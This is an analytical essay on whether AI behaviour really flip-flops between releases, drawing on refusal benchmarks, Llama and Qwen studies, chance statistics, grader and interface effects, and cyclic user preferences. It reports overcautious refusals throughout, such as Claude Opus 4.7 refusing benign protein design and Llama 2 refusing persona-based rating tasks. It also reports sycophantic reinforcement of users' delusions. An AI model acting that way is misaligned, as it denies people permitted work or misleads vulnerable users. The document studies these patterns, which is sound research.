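In its 2026 announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely, or responded in an overcautious or preachy way. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" but gave no refusal rate for either model.

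OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant offered to help with the physics but refused to help anyone hit a real target, listed what it was allowed to do, and then gave the formulas. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's weight and speed and started the calculation.

OpenAI points out that GPT-5.2 "eventually answers the question", so a judge with only two labels might count both answers as compliance and miss this improvement.

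OpenAI's statement describes a decrease in refusals from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3. This would be a reversal if refusals had increased from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI says only that GPT-5.2 refused too much, which may also have been true of earlier models. The other measured change, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is also a decrease, in stock refusals of harmful requests. The two decreases are on different measures, and there is no measured increase between them.

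The improvement in everyday conversation didn't necessarily extend to specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts in May 2026. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and 51.9% of those in the next risk category, so its refusals didn't follow the risk very closely. The other OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4 Mini, refused 4.3% of the harmless prompts. Because GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model and GPT-5.5 is a full-sized one, they are not successive releases of the same product, and the thirteenfold difference between them doesn't show that refusals increased from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

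### Claude and biology

RefusalBench does contain a proper series for Claude. Weidener and colleagues built 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the protein-design task stays the same while the target protein becomes more dangerous. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin ("dual-use", the category for the most dangerous targets).

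The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, each time with the same short system prompt, which described the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Three AI judges from companies with no model in the main comparison labeled each answer, and the researchers used the majority label. The table gives the refusal rates for three successive releases of Claude Opus.

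| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. In about 700 matched pairs of answers, each refused three times where the other answered. Opus 4.7 was much stricter. Going by the majority of the five answers to each prompt, it refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If a prompt were equally likely to change in either direction, all 23 would change in the same direction about once in four million tries.

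Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were benign, most of which asked for new proteins or for molecules that bind to human proteins, both ordinary tasks in drug development. The other two asked for scripts that handle data about dangerous organisms. Opus 4.7 was very consistent in its new refusals. The researchers counted 112 across the whole benchmark, close to the 115 there would be if all five answers to each of the 23 prompts had changed.

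The wording of the system prompt also affects these rates. On a sample of 36 prompts, the researchers tried four other wordings, and the benign refusal rate ranged from 42% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 83% to 100% for Opus 4.7. These swings of up to 20 points are large, but less than half the 43-point rise between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. All three Opus models had the same system prompt in the main test.

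Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression rather than a safety improvement, because Claude refused more legitimate work and the older models already refused 100% of the dual-use prompts. The change did make Claude less useful to biologists. But with the older models already at the maximum score, the benchmark can't show an improvement in catching dangerous requests. Opus 4.7 may be better at recognizing requests whose purpose is disguised, which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure.

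The change may come from outside the model. The judges attributed all but five of the 2,223 refusals from the study's four Claude models to safety policy, which suggests a filter with a few stock messages. The researchers therefore treat the refusal rates as a property of Anthropic's whole service, not of the weights alone.

RefusalBench also tested all three Opus models in the same month, so the table compares the models as Anthropic served them in May 2026 and doesn't show how Opus 4.5 behaved when it came out. Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of the benign prompts, close to the rates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, as we would expect if all three were behind the same filter. If Anthropic added such a filter after releasing Opus 4.5, users of that model would have seen a rise in refusals that RefusalBench can't detect.

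In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, Claude rarely refuses harmless requests. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4 refused 0.05% of benign requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%, a difference within the margins of error (0.07 and 0.09 points). *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, an analysis of the Opus 4.5 card, gives rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

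Opus 4.1 therefore has two figures, 0.08% and 0.13%. Its own card gives 0.08% as the overall rate and 0.13% as the rate without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers). The later card may use a different mode or a different test, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined. In the later set, the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which could be chance if the margins of error were similar to the earlier ones. In order of release, the three models' rates are 0.13%, 0.05% and 0.23%, which looks like a reversal only because a Sonnet model came out between two Opus models.

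Thinking lowered the refusal rate in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 (from 0.13% to 0.04% in Opus 4.1) but raised it in Opus 4.5. Comparing these releases could therefore produce different results with thinking on or off.

Opus 4.5 refused about one benign request in 430 on Anthropic's test and one in three on RefusalBench. Both figures can be right because Anthropic's test covers a range of sensitive topics, while RefusalBench concentrates on biology, where Anthropic is unusually cautious. A company could therefore accurately report almost no over-refusal even if biologists found its model nearly unusable.

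The figures in Anthropic's cards probably stop being comparable in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) introduced harder safeguard tests with Opus 4.6. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reports over-refusal "among the lowest" of any recent model. Claude may have become stricter in Opus 4.7 and then more permissive again in Opus 5. It is equally possible that Opus 5 rarely refuses the requests in Anthropic's test but still refuses most benign protein designs. Running the 141 RefusalBench prompts on Opus 5 would settle this. On the current evidence, Claude's refusal rate on biology stayed level and then rose, while its rate of stock refusals to harmful requests fell.

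### Why two studies disagree about Llama

Two studies of Llama seem to contradict each other. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that false refusals fell sharply from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal rose slightly over the same period, from 6.62% to 8.61%. Both studies tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (7B and 8B mean 7 and 8 billion weights). Both also had the models always choose the most probable next word, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the difference.

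Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to label texts, usually from the point of view of a particular kind of person. For example, they might ask a model how offensive or polite a Black person or a Muslim would find a text. The study covered 15 such personas and nine wordings of the request. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

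Al Hasan and Biswas used four existing collections of prompts and had an AI judge decide whether the model had refused. BOLD contains harmless text openings about people from Wikipedia, and XSTest pairs safe questions with similar unsafe ones. OR-Bench is a large set of harmless requests that look risky, and ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. The figures of 6.62% and 8.61% come only from the harmless part of ToxiGen.

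The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused, for Llama and for Qwen models of similar size. The last two rows are from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, and the others are from Al Hasan and Biswas.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 8.87 | 2.80 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| XSTest | 9.78 | 4.22 | 3.78 | 2.44 | 3.11 | 0.44 |
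| OR-Bench | 10.38 | 11.12 | 3.67 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 0.80 |
| ToxiGen | 6.62 | 17.08 | 8.61 | 3.24 | 2.67 | 3.32 |
| Politeness | 30.08 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Offensiveness | 76.54 | 23.45 | 6.12 | 0.39 | 2.07 | 0.19 |

Most of the contradiction disappears when all six prompt sets are compared. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal fell on five of them, including three of the four that Al Hasan and Biswas used. The exception is ToxiGen, but "slightly up" leaves out Llama 3, where over-refusal more than doubled from Llama 2 before halving in Llama 3.1. The margins of error are about 0.2 points, so this reversal is clear. Over-refusal on OR-Bench also rose and then fell, though the rise from Llama 2 to Llama 3 was less than one point.

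The difference in scoring probably matters less than the difference in prompts. A list of opening phrases misses any refusal that begins another way, so it would exaggerate the decline if newer Llama models had changed their wording. But the Llama 3 refusals that Al Hasan and Biswas quote all begin with "I cannot", which is on the list. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B still gave no reason in 77% of its refusals and often used a template. The list could also count some answers as refusals, because it includes "No," which could open a genuine answer to a question about what someone would find offensive. Applying the list to the answers that Al Hasan and Biswas collected would show how much the scoring contributes.

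The prompts, by contrast, ask for different things. The offensiveness prompts, three-quarters of which Llama 2 refused, ask the model to speak for a group, for example by rating a text from a Black person's perspective. A ToxiGen statement mentions a group but doesn't ask the model to speak for anyone. Llama 3 may be less sensitive than Llama 2 to requests to speak for a group and more sensitive to the mere mention of one. In one published example, a user writes about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 refuses to give a response that might seem discriminatory.

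Small changes in prompt format also affect refusal rates. Llama 3 refused 55% of the offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely, compared with an average of 23% across all formats, some of which told it to reply only with a label. Its refusal rate was 14 percentage points lower without a persona.

The 17.08% for Llama 3 in Al Hasan and Biswas's results is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that refusal tendencies are stable within a model family. Llama's record is better described as a downward trend in refusals of most harmless prompts, with a reversal on harmless statements about demographic groups. Because Meta publishes the weights, anyone can repeat these tests on exactly the same models, which isn't possible with the Claude results if Anthropic changes its filters.

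### Qwen and Gemma

The Qwen models in the table refuse so rarely that changes between releases are easy to overlook, but two of their trends reverse. On OR-Bench, over-refusal rose from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and fell in Qwen2.5, while on ToxiGen it fell and then rose. Both patterns exceed the margins of error of about a tenth of a point and come from the same three models and the same judge. Results on the offensiveness prompts follow the OR-Bench pattern.

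Each round of training probably affected different kinds of prompts differently, since making the model stricter overall in Qwen2 and less strict again in Qwen2.5 could not produce both patterns. The changes are small, at most about two percentage points, and few users would notice them.

A larger Qwen model changed much more, from refusing 17% of the offensiveness prompts in Qwen1.5 32B to refusing none in Qwen2.5 32B. This counts as a step down rather than a reversal because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested no model of that size from the generation in between. Ford and colleagues measured an increase in stock refusals in Qwen, but on harmful prompts and in a different line of models. Alibaba's record therefore has steps in both directions and only small reversals.

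Google's open-weight Gemma models refused more often in their second generation. On the offensiveness prompts, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% in Gemma 7B to 13.2% in Gemma 2 9B, its nearest equivalent. The rate for the smallest model, labeled 2B in both generations, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, so the 9B model's larger size doesn't explain the whole increase. Almost all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals depended on the persona, since it refused almost none of the same rating requests without one.

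The test covered only two generations, so it shows a single increase, which may be limited to prompts that ask the model to take a particular group's point of view. It also provides little evidence about Gemini, the family behind Google's chatbot. RefusalBench included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which refused 3.8% of the benign biology prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which refused none, but these are two sizes of one generation, so comparing them can't show a change between releases.

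## How often chance and measurement produce apparent reversals

Several of the reversals described so far are too large to be sampling error. They could still be accidents, because reversals are common even when nothing connects one release to the next. Suppose the number of emoji per hundred answers varies independently from release to release around a constant average. Three successive releases can then fall in six equally likely orders. The second release has the highest count in two of these orders and the lowest in another two, so the trend reverses with probability 2/3.

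Wallis and Moore (1941), in *A Significance Test for Time Series and Other Ordered Observations*, derived this figure while studying crop production, which rose and fell without following the business cycle. They suspected that weather, insects and plant diseases made the harvests close to random. Their result holds for any continuous distribution, because only the order of the values matters. A series of N unconnected releases averages 2(N − 2)/3 peaks and troughs in total, or two in a series of five.

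A behavior that alternates between rising and falling from one release to the next looks more like an oscillation. If all orders of the values are equally likely, the chance of this pattern is the share of orders that alternate. *A Survey of Alternating Permutations* (Stanley, 2009) traces the count of these orders to Désiré André in 1879. Five values have 120 possible orders. Sixteen alternate starting with a fall and sixteen starting with a rise, so the chance is 32/120, or 27%. For longer series, each extra release multiplies the chance by roughly 2/π, or 0.64.

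The table compares this with another chance process, a random walk, in which each release moves up or down from the previous release's level with equal probability.

| Releases | Chance of strict alternation around a constant average | Chance if each release moves randomly from the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 13% |
| 7 | 11% | 3% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 0.8% |

By this standard, the changes in ChatGPT's emoji use are unremarkable. Emoji use rose, fell and rose again over four measured releases, and unconnected releases would alternate like this 42% of the time. The over-refusal rates for the small Llama and Qwen models form twelve series of three releases each. Seven of these series reverse, and about eight would if the releases were unconnected. The changes may still have been deliberate, but the pattern alone doesn't show that one change led to the next.

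Chance alternation is more likely to turn up when someone searches many behaviors for it. With ten unrelated behaviors, the probability that at least one alternates strictly by chance is 96% over five releases and still 36% over nine. For this reason, Wallis and Moore insist that researchers choose what to test before they look at the data, and they blame many spurious findings on failure to do so.

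Successive changes are also negatively correlated in the constant-average case. If the three levels are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the changes are x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, so a high x₂ raises the first and lowers the second. If each level has variance σ², each change has variance 2σ² and their covariance is −σ², so their correlation is −σ²/2σ² = −1/2. Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, warns forecasters about the same effect, in which taking differences of an already stable series creates a strong negative correlation.

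A tendency for large decreases to follow large increases isn't by itself evidence that a developer was correcting the increases. A process that regularly overshoots its average would push the correlation between successive changes below −1/2, but it takes many releases to distinguish −0.5 from −0.7.

### Sampling error and real scatter

A measured level can differ from the average because the test used few prompts or because the release really was different. Adding prompts reduces only the first kind of difference.

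Suppose a model's true refusal rate rises from 30% to 31% to 32% over three releases, and a tester draws 35 new prompts for each release. The standard error of each measured rate is almost 8 percentage points, much larger than the trend, so the middle release will look like a peak or a trough about two-thirds of the time. With 35,000 prompts per release, the standard error is a quarter of a point, and a false reversal appears less than 1% of the time.

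Now suppose that the true rates for three successive releases are 30%, 34% and 29%, and that the differences come from chance variation in training. A larger test will narrow the margin of error and confirm the reversal with more certainty, but it can't show whether the reversal has a cause worth looking for.

Randomness in the models' answers also adds some sampling error. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, 5% to 12% of the prompts received more than one label over five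 runs. Many of these flips cancel out in an overall refusal rate, but their frequency depends heavily on the type of prompt. Labels were unstable for nearly 90% of requests for copyrighted material and for none of the requests about self-harm.

Developers don't publish how much chance in training changes a model's behavior between releases, but researchers have trained the same model several times on the same data with only the seed changed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the share of answers that lacked a requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change the study made to the data or the training recipe. Yet the model's written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. If deployed models are similar, a reversal in length deserves more attention than a reversal in formatting.

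*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found more moderate differences in cognitive biases across three seeds, and the average over the seeds was a good guide to the fully trained model. A developer can't average releases, since users get one model at a time. But a developer tests candidates before launch and can reject an odd one, so behavior may vary less between releases than between seeds.

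Three runs are also far too few to measure how much results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates one standard deviation between seeds at 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. An estimate of normal variation from three releases is just as uncertain, so anyone relying on it can hardly tell whether a ten-point change is unusual.

### After an extreme release

People write mostly about releases that behave unusually, such as one that was strangely flattering or one that refused to explain how to kill a computer process, and then they watch what the next release does. The next release will usually be less extreme even if the developer does nothing to correct the behavior, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

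If values are independent, the chance that the latest of n is the highest so far is 1/n (Benestad, 2008). So if the fifth release is the most flattering yet, the sixth has a 1/6 chance of being even more flattering and a 5/6 chance of being less so. On average, the sixth release's flattery will return to the usual level. A developer who responded to complaints with a useless fix would see the same improvement and would probably credit the fix.

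Regression to the mean can look like overcorrection. After an unusually flattering release, the next one will on average return to the usual level, but individual releases scatter around that level. If the scatter is symmetrical, the next release will fall on the opposite side of it about half the time. Users would then see a model go from too flattering to too cold, although nobody had corrected anything.

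Some returns from an extreme can be explained without regression to the mean. The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, has a known cause. Llama 2 is a less clear case. It became known for its refusals, so a study that starts with it starts from an extreme. But regression would produce a single drop to the usual level, and on most prompt sets refusals fell again from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

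### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Even without noise, flaws in a test can make a change appear to go in the wrong direction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of two releases, contains several examples. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a longer series of releases, the same flaws could produce a false reversal.

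In the revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what a coin would achieve. The study's counts make it possible to separate the two kinds of number:

| Numbers | GPT-4 correct, March | GPT-4 correct, June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |

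The June version called almost every number composite. Its accuracy would therefore collapse on a test containing only primes and improve greatly on one containing only composites.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study contained only primes. When they tried 500 composites without small factors, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that the default answer had changed and that the study offered no evidence of a loss of capability. A capability is something the model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can easily change a model's behavior without changing its capabilities.

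Chen and colleagues interpreted the March answers more favorably. They inspected eight of them, judged the reasoning mostly sound and found seven correct conclusions. But in one such answer, GPT-4 listed every prime that could divide 19,997 and then declared the number prime without doing any of the divisions. The 70.4% for composites is also consistent with guessing. About two-thirds of the composites in the study's range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit, so a model could score nearly that well by identifying those and calling every other number prime.

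Despite the objection, the change still belongs in a history of flip-flopping, because a model's default guess is part of its behavior. But if the model later went back to answering "prime", that would be a reversal in its guessing, not a recovery of mathematical skill.

The refusal results are more solid. The researchers read each answer and judged that GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion-poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5's rates rose slightly on both sets of questions. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 twice at each date to see how much its opinions varied by chance. Its answers differed between repeated runs on 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, but between the two versions on 27%, so most of that difference was a real change.

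The change in answer length depended on the question. GPT-4's average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step and gave only its answer. On sensitive questions, the average fell from 652 characters to 141, partly because refusals became curt. On opinion questions, it more than doubled, from 30 characters to 69, as GPT-4 began to explain that it had no personal opinions. A tester who changed the mix of questions between releases could therefore find either an increase or a decrease in average length.

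The coding test had a scoring fault. Chen and colleagues sent each answer straight to an automatic checker, and the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The score fell because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the checker couldn't run code with those marks. With the extra text removed, the score rose from 52% to 70%, though that rise is uncertain because there were only 50 problems.

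### The same model through two interfaces

Most researchers test models through the API, while most people use an app or a website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used the same 14 opening messages with each model, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Kimi K2, another model, played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Two research assistants scored each reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help.

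| Model and interface | Harmful behavior (standard error) | Helpful behavior (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both interfaces. But someone who tested GPT-4o first in ChatGPT, then through the API and then in ChatGPT again would expect scores for harmful behavior of about 7, 13 and 7. That would look like a reversal, even though the model hadn't changed. For GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues report slightly more harmful behavior in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

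They also compared their October 2025 API results with mid-August results for the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, a public benchmark. The endpoint for GPT-5's chat model showed roughly ten times more harmful than helpful behavior in August, but by October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal. The endpoint's name is an alias, and OpenAI had probably replaced the model behind it. Anyone who assumed that the model was the same would mistake the largest change in the audit for noise.

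Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found an even larger difference between interfaces. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument for ethnic separation from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a number in all 15 attempts on Anthropic's website, but the same version gave a rating of 25 in all 20 attempts through the API.

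Scarso and colleagues write that this refusal eroded in the following release, but their evidence for Claude doesn't quite show this. They tested the next version, Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 hadn't refused either. On the website they tested Opus 4.1 and then Opus 4.6, which gave a rating. The refusal disappeared somewhere between those two versions, and a change to the website's system prompt could be responsible.

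Mixing API and website results from the same data can produce a large false reversal. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 never refused through the API, but Opus 4.1 always refused on the website. Combining that website result with the API results for the other two models gives refusal rates of 0%, 100% and 0%.

A researcher can't fix this by adding a constant correction for the interface, because the gap can go in either direction. In November 2025, GPT-4.1 rated the argument 22 points higher through the API than on the web, while in February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro rated it 21 points lower. Scores can also differ between API routes. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, after its scores differed from those of the developers' own endpoints by up to 10 points. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests through OpenRouter, which may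 account for part of the gap they found.

Averages can also mislead. On the web, xAI's Grok gave the argument an average score of 33 in late October, 71 two weeks later and 5.5 in February, while the API scores for each model stayed almost constant. The rise followed an unannounced change, after which scores that had ranged from 10 to 92 settled between 70 and 75. In February, 13 of the 15 answers were bare zeros, and in another Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues treat this as a malfunction, but the average alone would look the same if Grok had come to reject the argument.

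### Changes in the grader

The model that grades the answers also gets new releases. Larsen had two models label the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 83.1% as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 79.3%. If a tester switched from the first grader to the second between two releases, the measured refusal rate would fall by 3.8 percentage points even if the tested model's behavior had not changed.

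One such replacement can produce two false turning points. Suppose the true refusal rate rises from 80% to 83%, 86% and 89% over four releases, but a new grader that gives rates four points lower replaces the old one before the third release is tested. The measured rates are 80%, 83%, 82% and 85%, so a steady rise appears as a rise, a fall and another rise. The tester may not know about the replacement, because a grader called by an alias can change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 as their automatic grader.

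Human raters are also inconsistent when a behavior is hard to define. In the delusion audit, the two research assistants' scores correlated at only 0.21 for sycophancy, compared with 0.68 for suggestions to seek help. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5 about sycophancy than with the other assistant. The audit's main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, but those results involved huge differences. Changing raters could easily hide a modest change in sycophancy or create a false one.

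Using the same grader for every release cancels out its biases only if it makes the same mistakes on each one. For example, a grader might recognize 95% of blunt refusals but only 70% of refusals that include an explanation and an alternative. Suppose three releases each refuse 40% of the prompts, the first and third bluntly and the second with explanations and alternatives. The measured refusal rates would be 38%, 28% and 38%, so the model would appear to become more permissive and then stricter again, when only the wording of its refusals had changed.

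## Cyclic preferences and the evidence that people have them

A real reversal can happen without a mistake by the developer. If users' preferences are cyclic, every style loses to some other style, so a developer who always switches to the style users prefer will never stop switching.

A preference matrix is a table giving the probability that people prefer each answer to each other answer, so the two entries for a pair add up to one. Preferences are transitive if, whenever most people prefer A to B and B to C, most people also prefer A to C. In a Condorcet cycle, most people prefer each answer to the next one and the last answer to the first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so three answers are enough to study the problem.

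Suppose style A is friendly, B is brief and C is thorough, and users fall into three equal groups. One group ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. Each entry in the matrix is the share of users who prefer the row's style to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each user's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we add up their votes.

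If the current release has style C, an A/B test against style B will favor B. Once B is the default, a test will favor A over B, and once A is the default, a test will favor C over A. The developer follows a two-to-one vote each time and ends up back at C. Any trait that differs between the styles, such as length, must reverse direction along the way. Under some conditions, training can also go around such a loop when a model learns from its own answers.

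The groups needn't be the same size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the cycle remains as long as each group has less than half of the users. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%.

Users with other rankings can break the cycle, though. Three styles allow six rankings, and Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six produce a cycle. They also prove that if people draw their rankings at random, with no answer too strongly favored, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real voters' rankings have more in common than random ones. According to *BallotRank* (2026), one candidate beat every other in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, though one option did so in only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls. Ties may account for some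 of the cases where no option beat every other.

A cycle also matters less if some other answer beats all of its members. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them. A developer who found the fourth would have no reason to switch to another.

### Cycles within one person

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described how a person's choices can cycle. One of his sets of gambles, reprinted in *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), runs from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step the chance rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents. Someone comparing two neighboring gambles may hardly notice the difference in odds and choose the bigger prize. The difference in odds between the two end gambles is obvious, so the same person may choose the safer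 one. Four swaps, each for a slightly bigger prize, would take this person from the $4.00 gamble, worth $1.83 on average, to the $5.00 gamble, worth $1.46. They would then swap that for the $4.00 gamble they started with.

Instructions to annotators can produce the same cyclic pattern, even when annotators follow them exactly. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, had to choose the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. Suppose that three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, and that each is slightly more accurate than the next shorter one. An annotator who can't see the small differences in accuracy will prefer the 100-word answer to the 200-word one, and the 200-word answer to the 300-word one. But if the difference in accuracy between the shortest and the longest is large enough to notice, the annotator will prefer the 300-word answer to the 100-word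 one.

People respond to several qualities when they judge answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. This alone can't produce a cycle, because if a person always gives each quality the same weight, the weighted sum is a single score, and choices based on a single score can't cycle. The weights have to change from one comparison to the next, as in Tversky's gambles, or differ between people, as they might in the three groups.

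### Why one score per answer is not enough

In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, the log-odds of a preference, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Around any loop, these differences cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

In the three-group example, each two-thirds majority has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 and no scores can fit them. The closest fit gives all three styles the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

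Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that Bradley-Terry scores fit preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, which is a stricter condition than having no Condorcet cycle. In one of Xing's examples, about 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, so there is no cycle. But a Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If people compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the model would put A first. A developer who changed the mix of comparisons could therefore reverse which of the two training favors, without anyone's preferences changing.

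General preference models avoid this limit by giving each answer more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each answer as a vector. In the simplest case, with two numbers per answer and vectors of equal length, each answer is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and

log-odds of A over B = k · sin(θ_B − θ_A)

where k sets the strength of the preferences. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees makes each one beat the next by the same margin, and k = 0.8 gives exactly the two-thirds majorities of the example. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which one of the two numbers is the score and the other is the same for every answer.

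Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that this design, with a fixed number of dimensions, can't always represent both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it. Their model adds an ordinary score to the circular part, so an answer with a high enough score can beat every answer in the cycle.

### Preferences on a single scale

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that, ties aside, majority preferences can't cycle if the options lie on one scale and every voter has single-peaked preferences. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one ideal point on the scale and likes options less the farther they lie from it in either direction.

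The proof is short for three answers that are cool, moderate and warm. Anyone who prefers cool to moderate must have an ideal point cooler than moderate, and so must also prefer moderate to warm. If a majority prefers cool to moderate, that same majority prefers cool to warm, so warm can't beat cool, as a cycle would require. The same argument starting from warm rules out a cycle in the other direction.

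So if users judged only warmth, and judged it in this way, a majority cycle couldn't explain why ChatGPT became cooler with GPT-5 and warmer again with GPT-5.1. For a cycle to explain it, users would also have to weigh a second quality, such as length or accuracy. Otherwise the cause would have to be something else, such as a fix that overshot or tastes that change with use.

Black's result still allows some reversals on a single scale. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, the median user's ideal is 5, and users dislike too much warmth as strongly as too little. The majority then always prefers the answer closer to 5. A developer could release models at 1, 8, 3 and 6, reversing direction twice, and a majority would prefer each model to the one before. But these swings must shrink, and the developer can never return to a level the majority has already rejected, so swings that stay the same size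 need another explanation.

The result also fails if enough users like the middle option least. In the three-group example, suppose A is warm, B is moderate and C is cool. Only the group that ranks cool first, warm second and moderate last does not have single-peaked preferences. These users might want either a plain tool or a real companion, and find half-hearted friendliness worse than both. If they make up a third of users, as in the example, preferences about warmth alone can produce a cycle.

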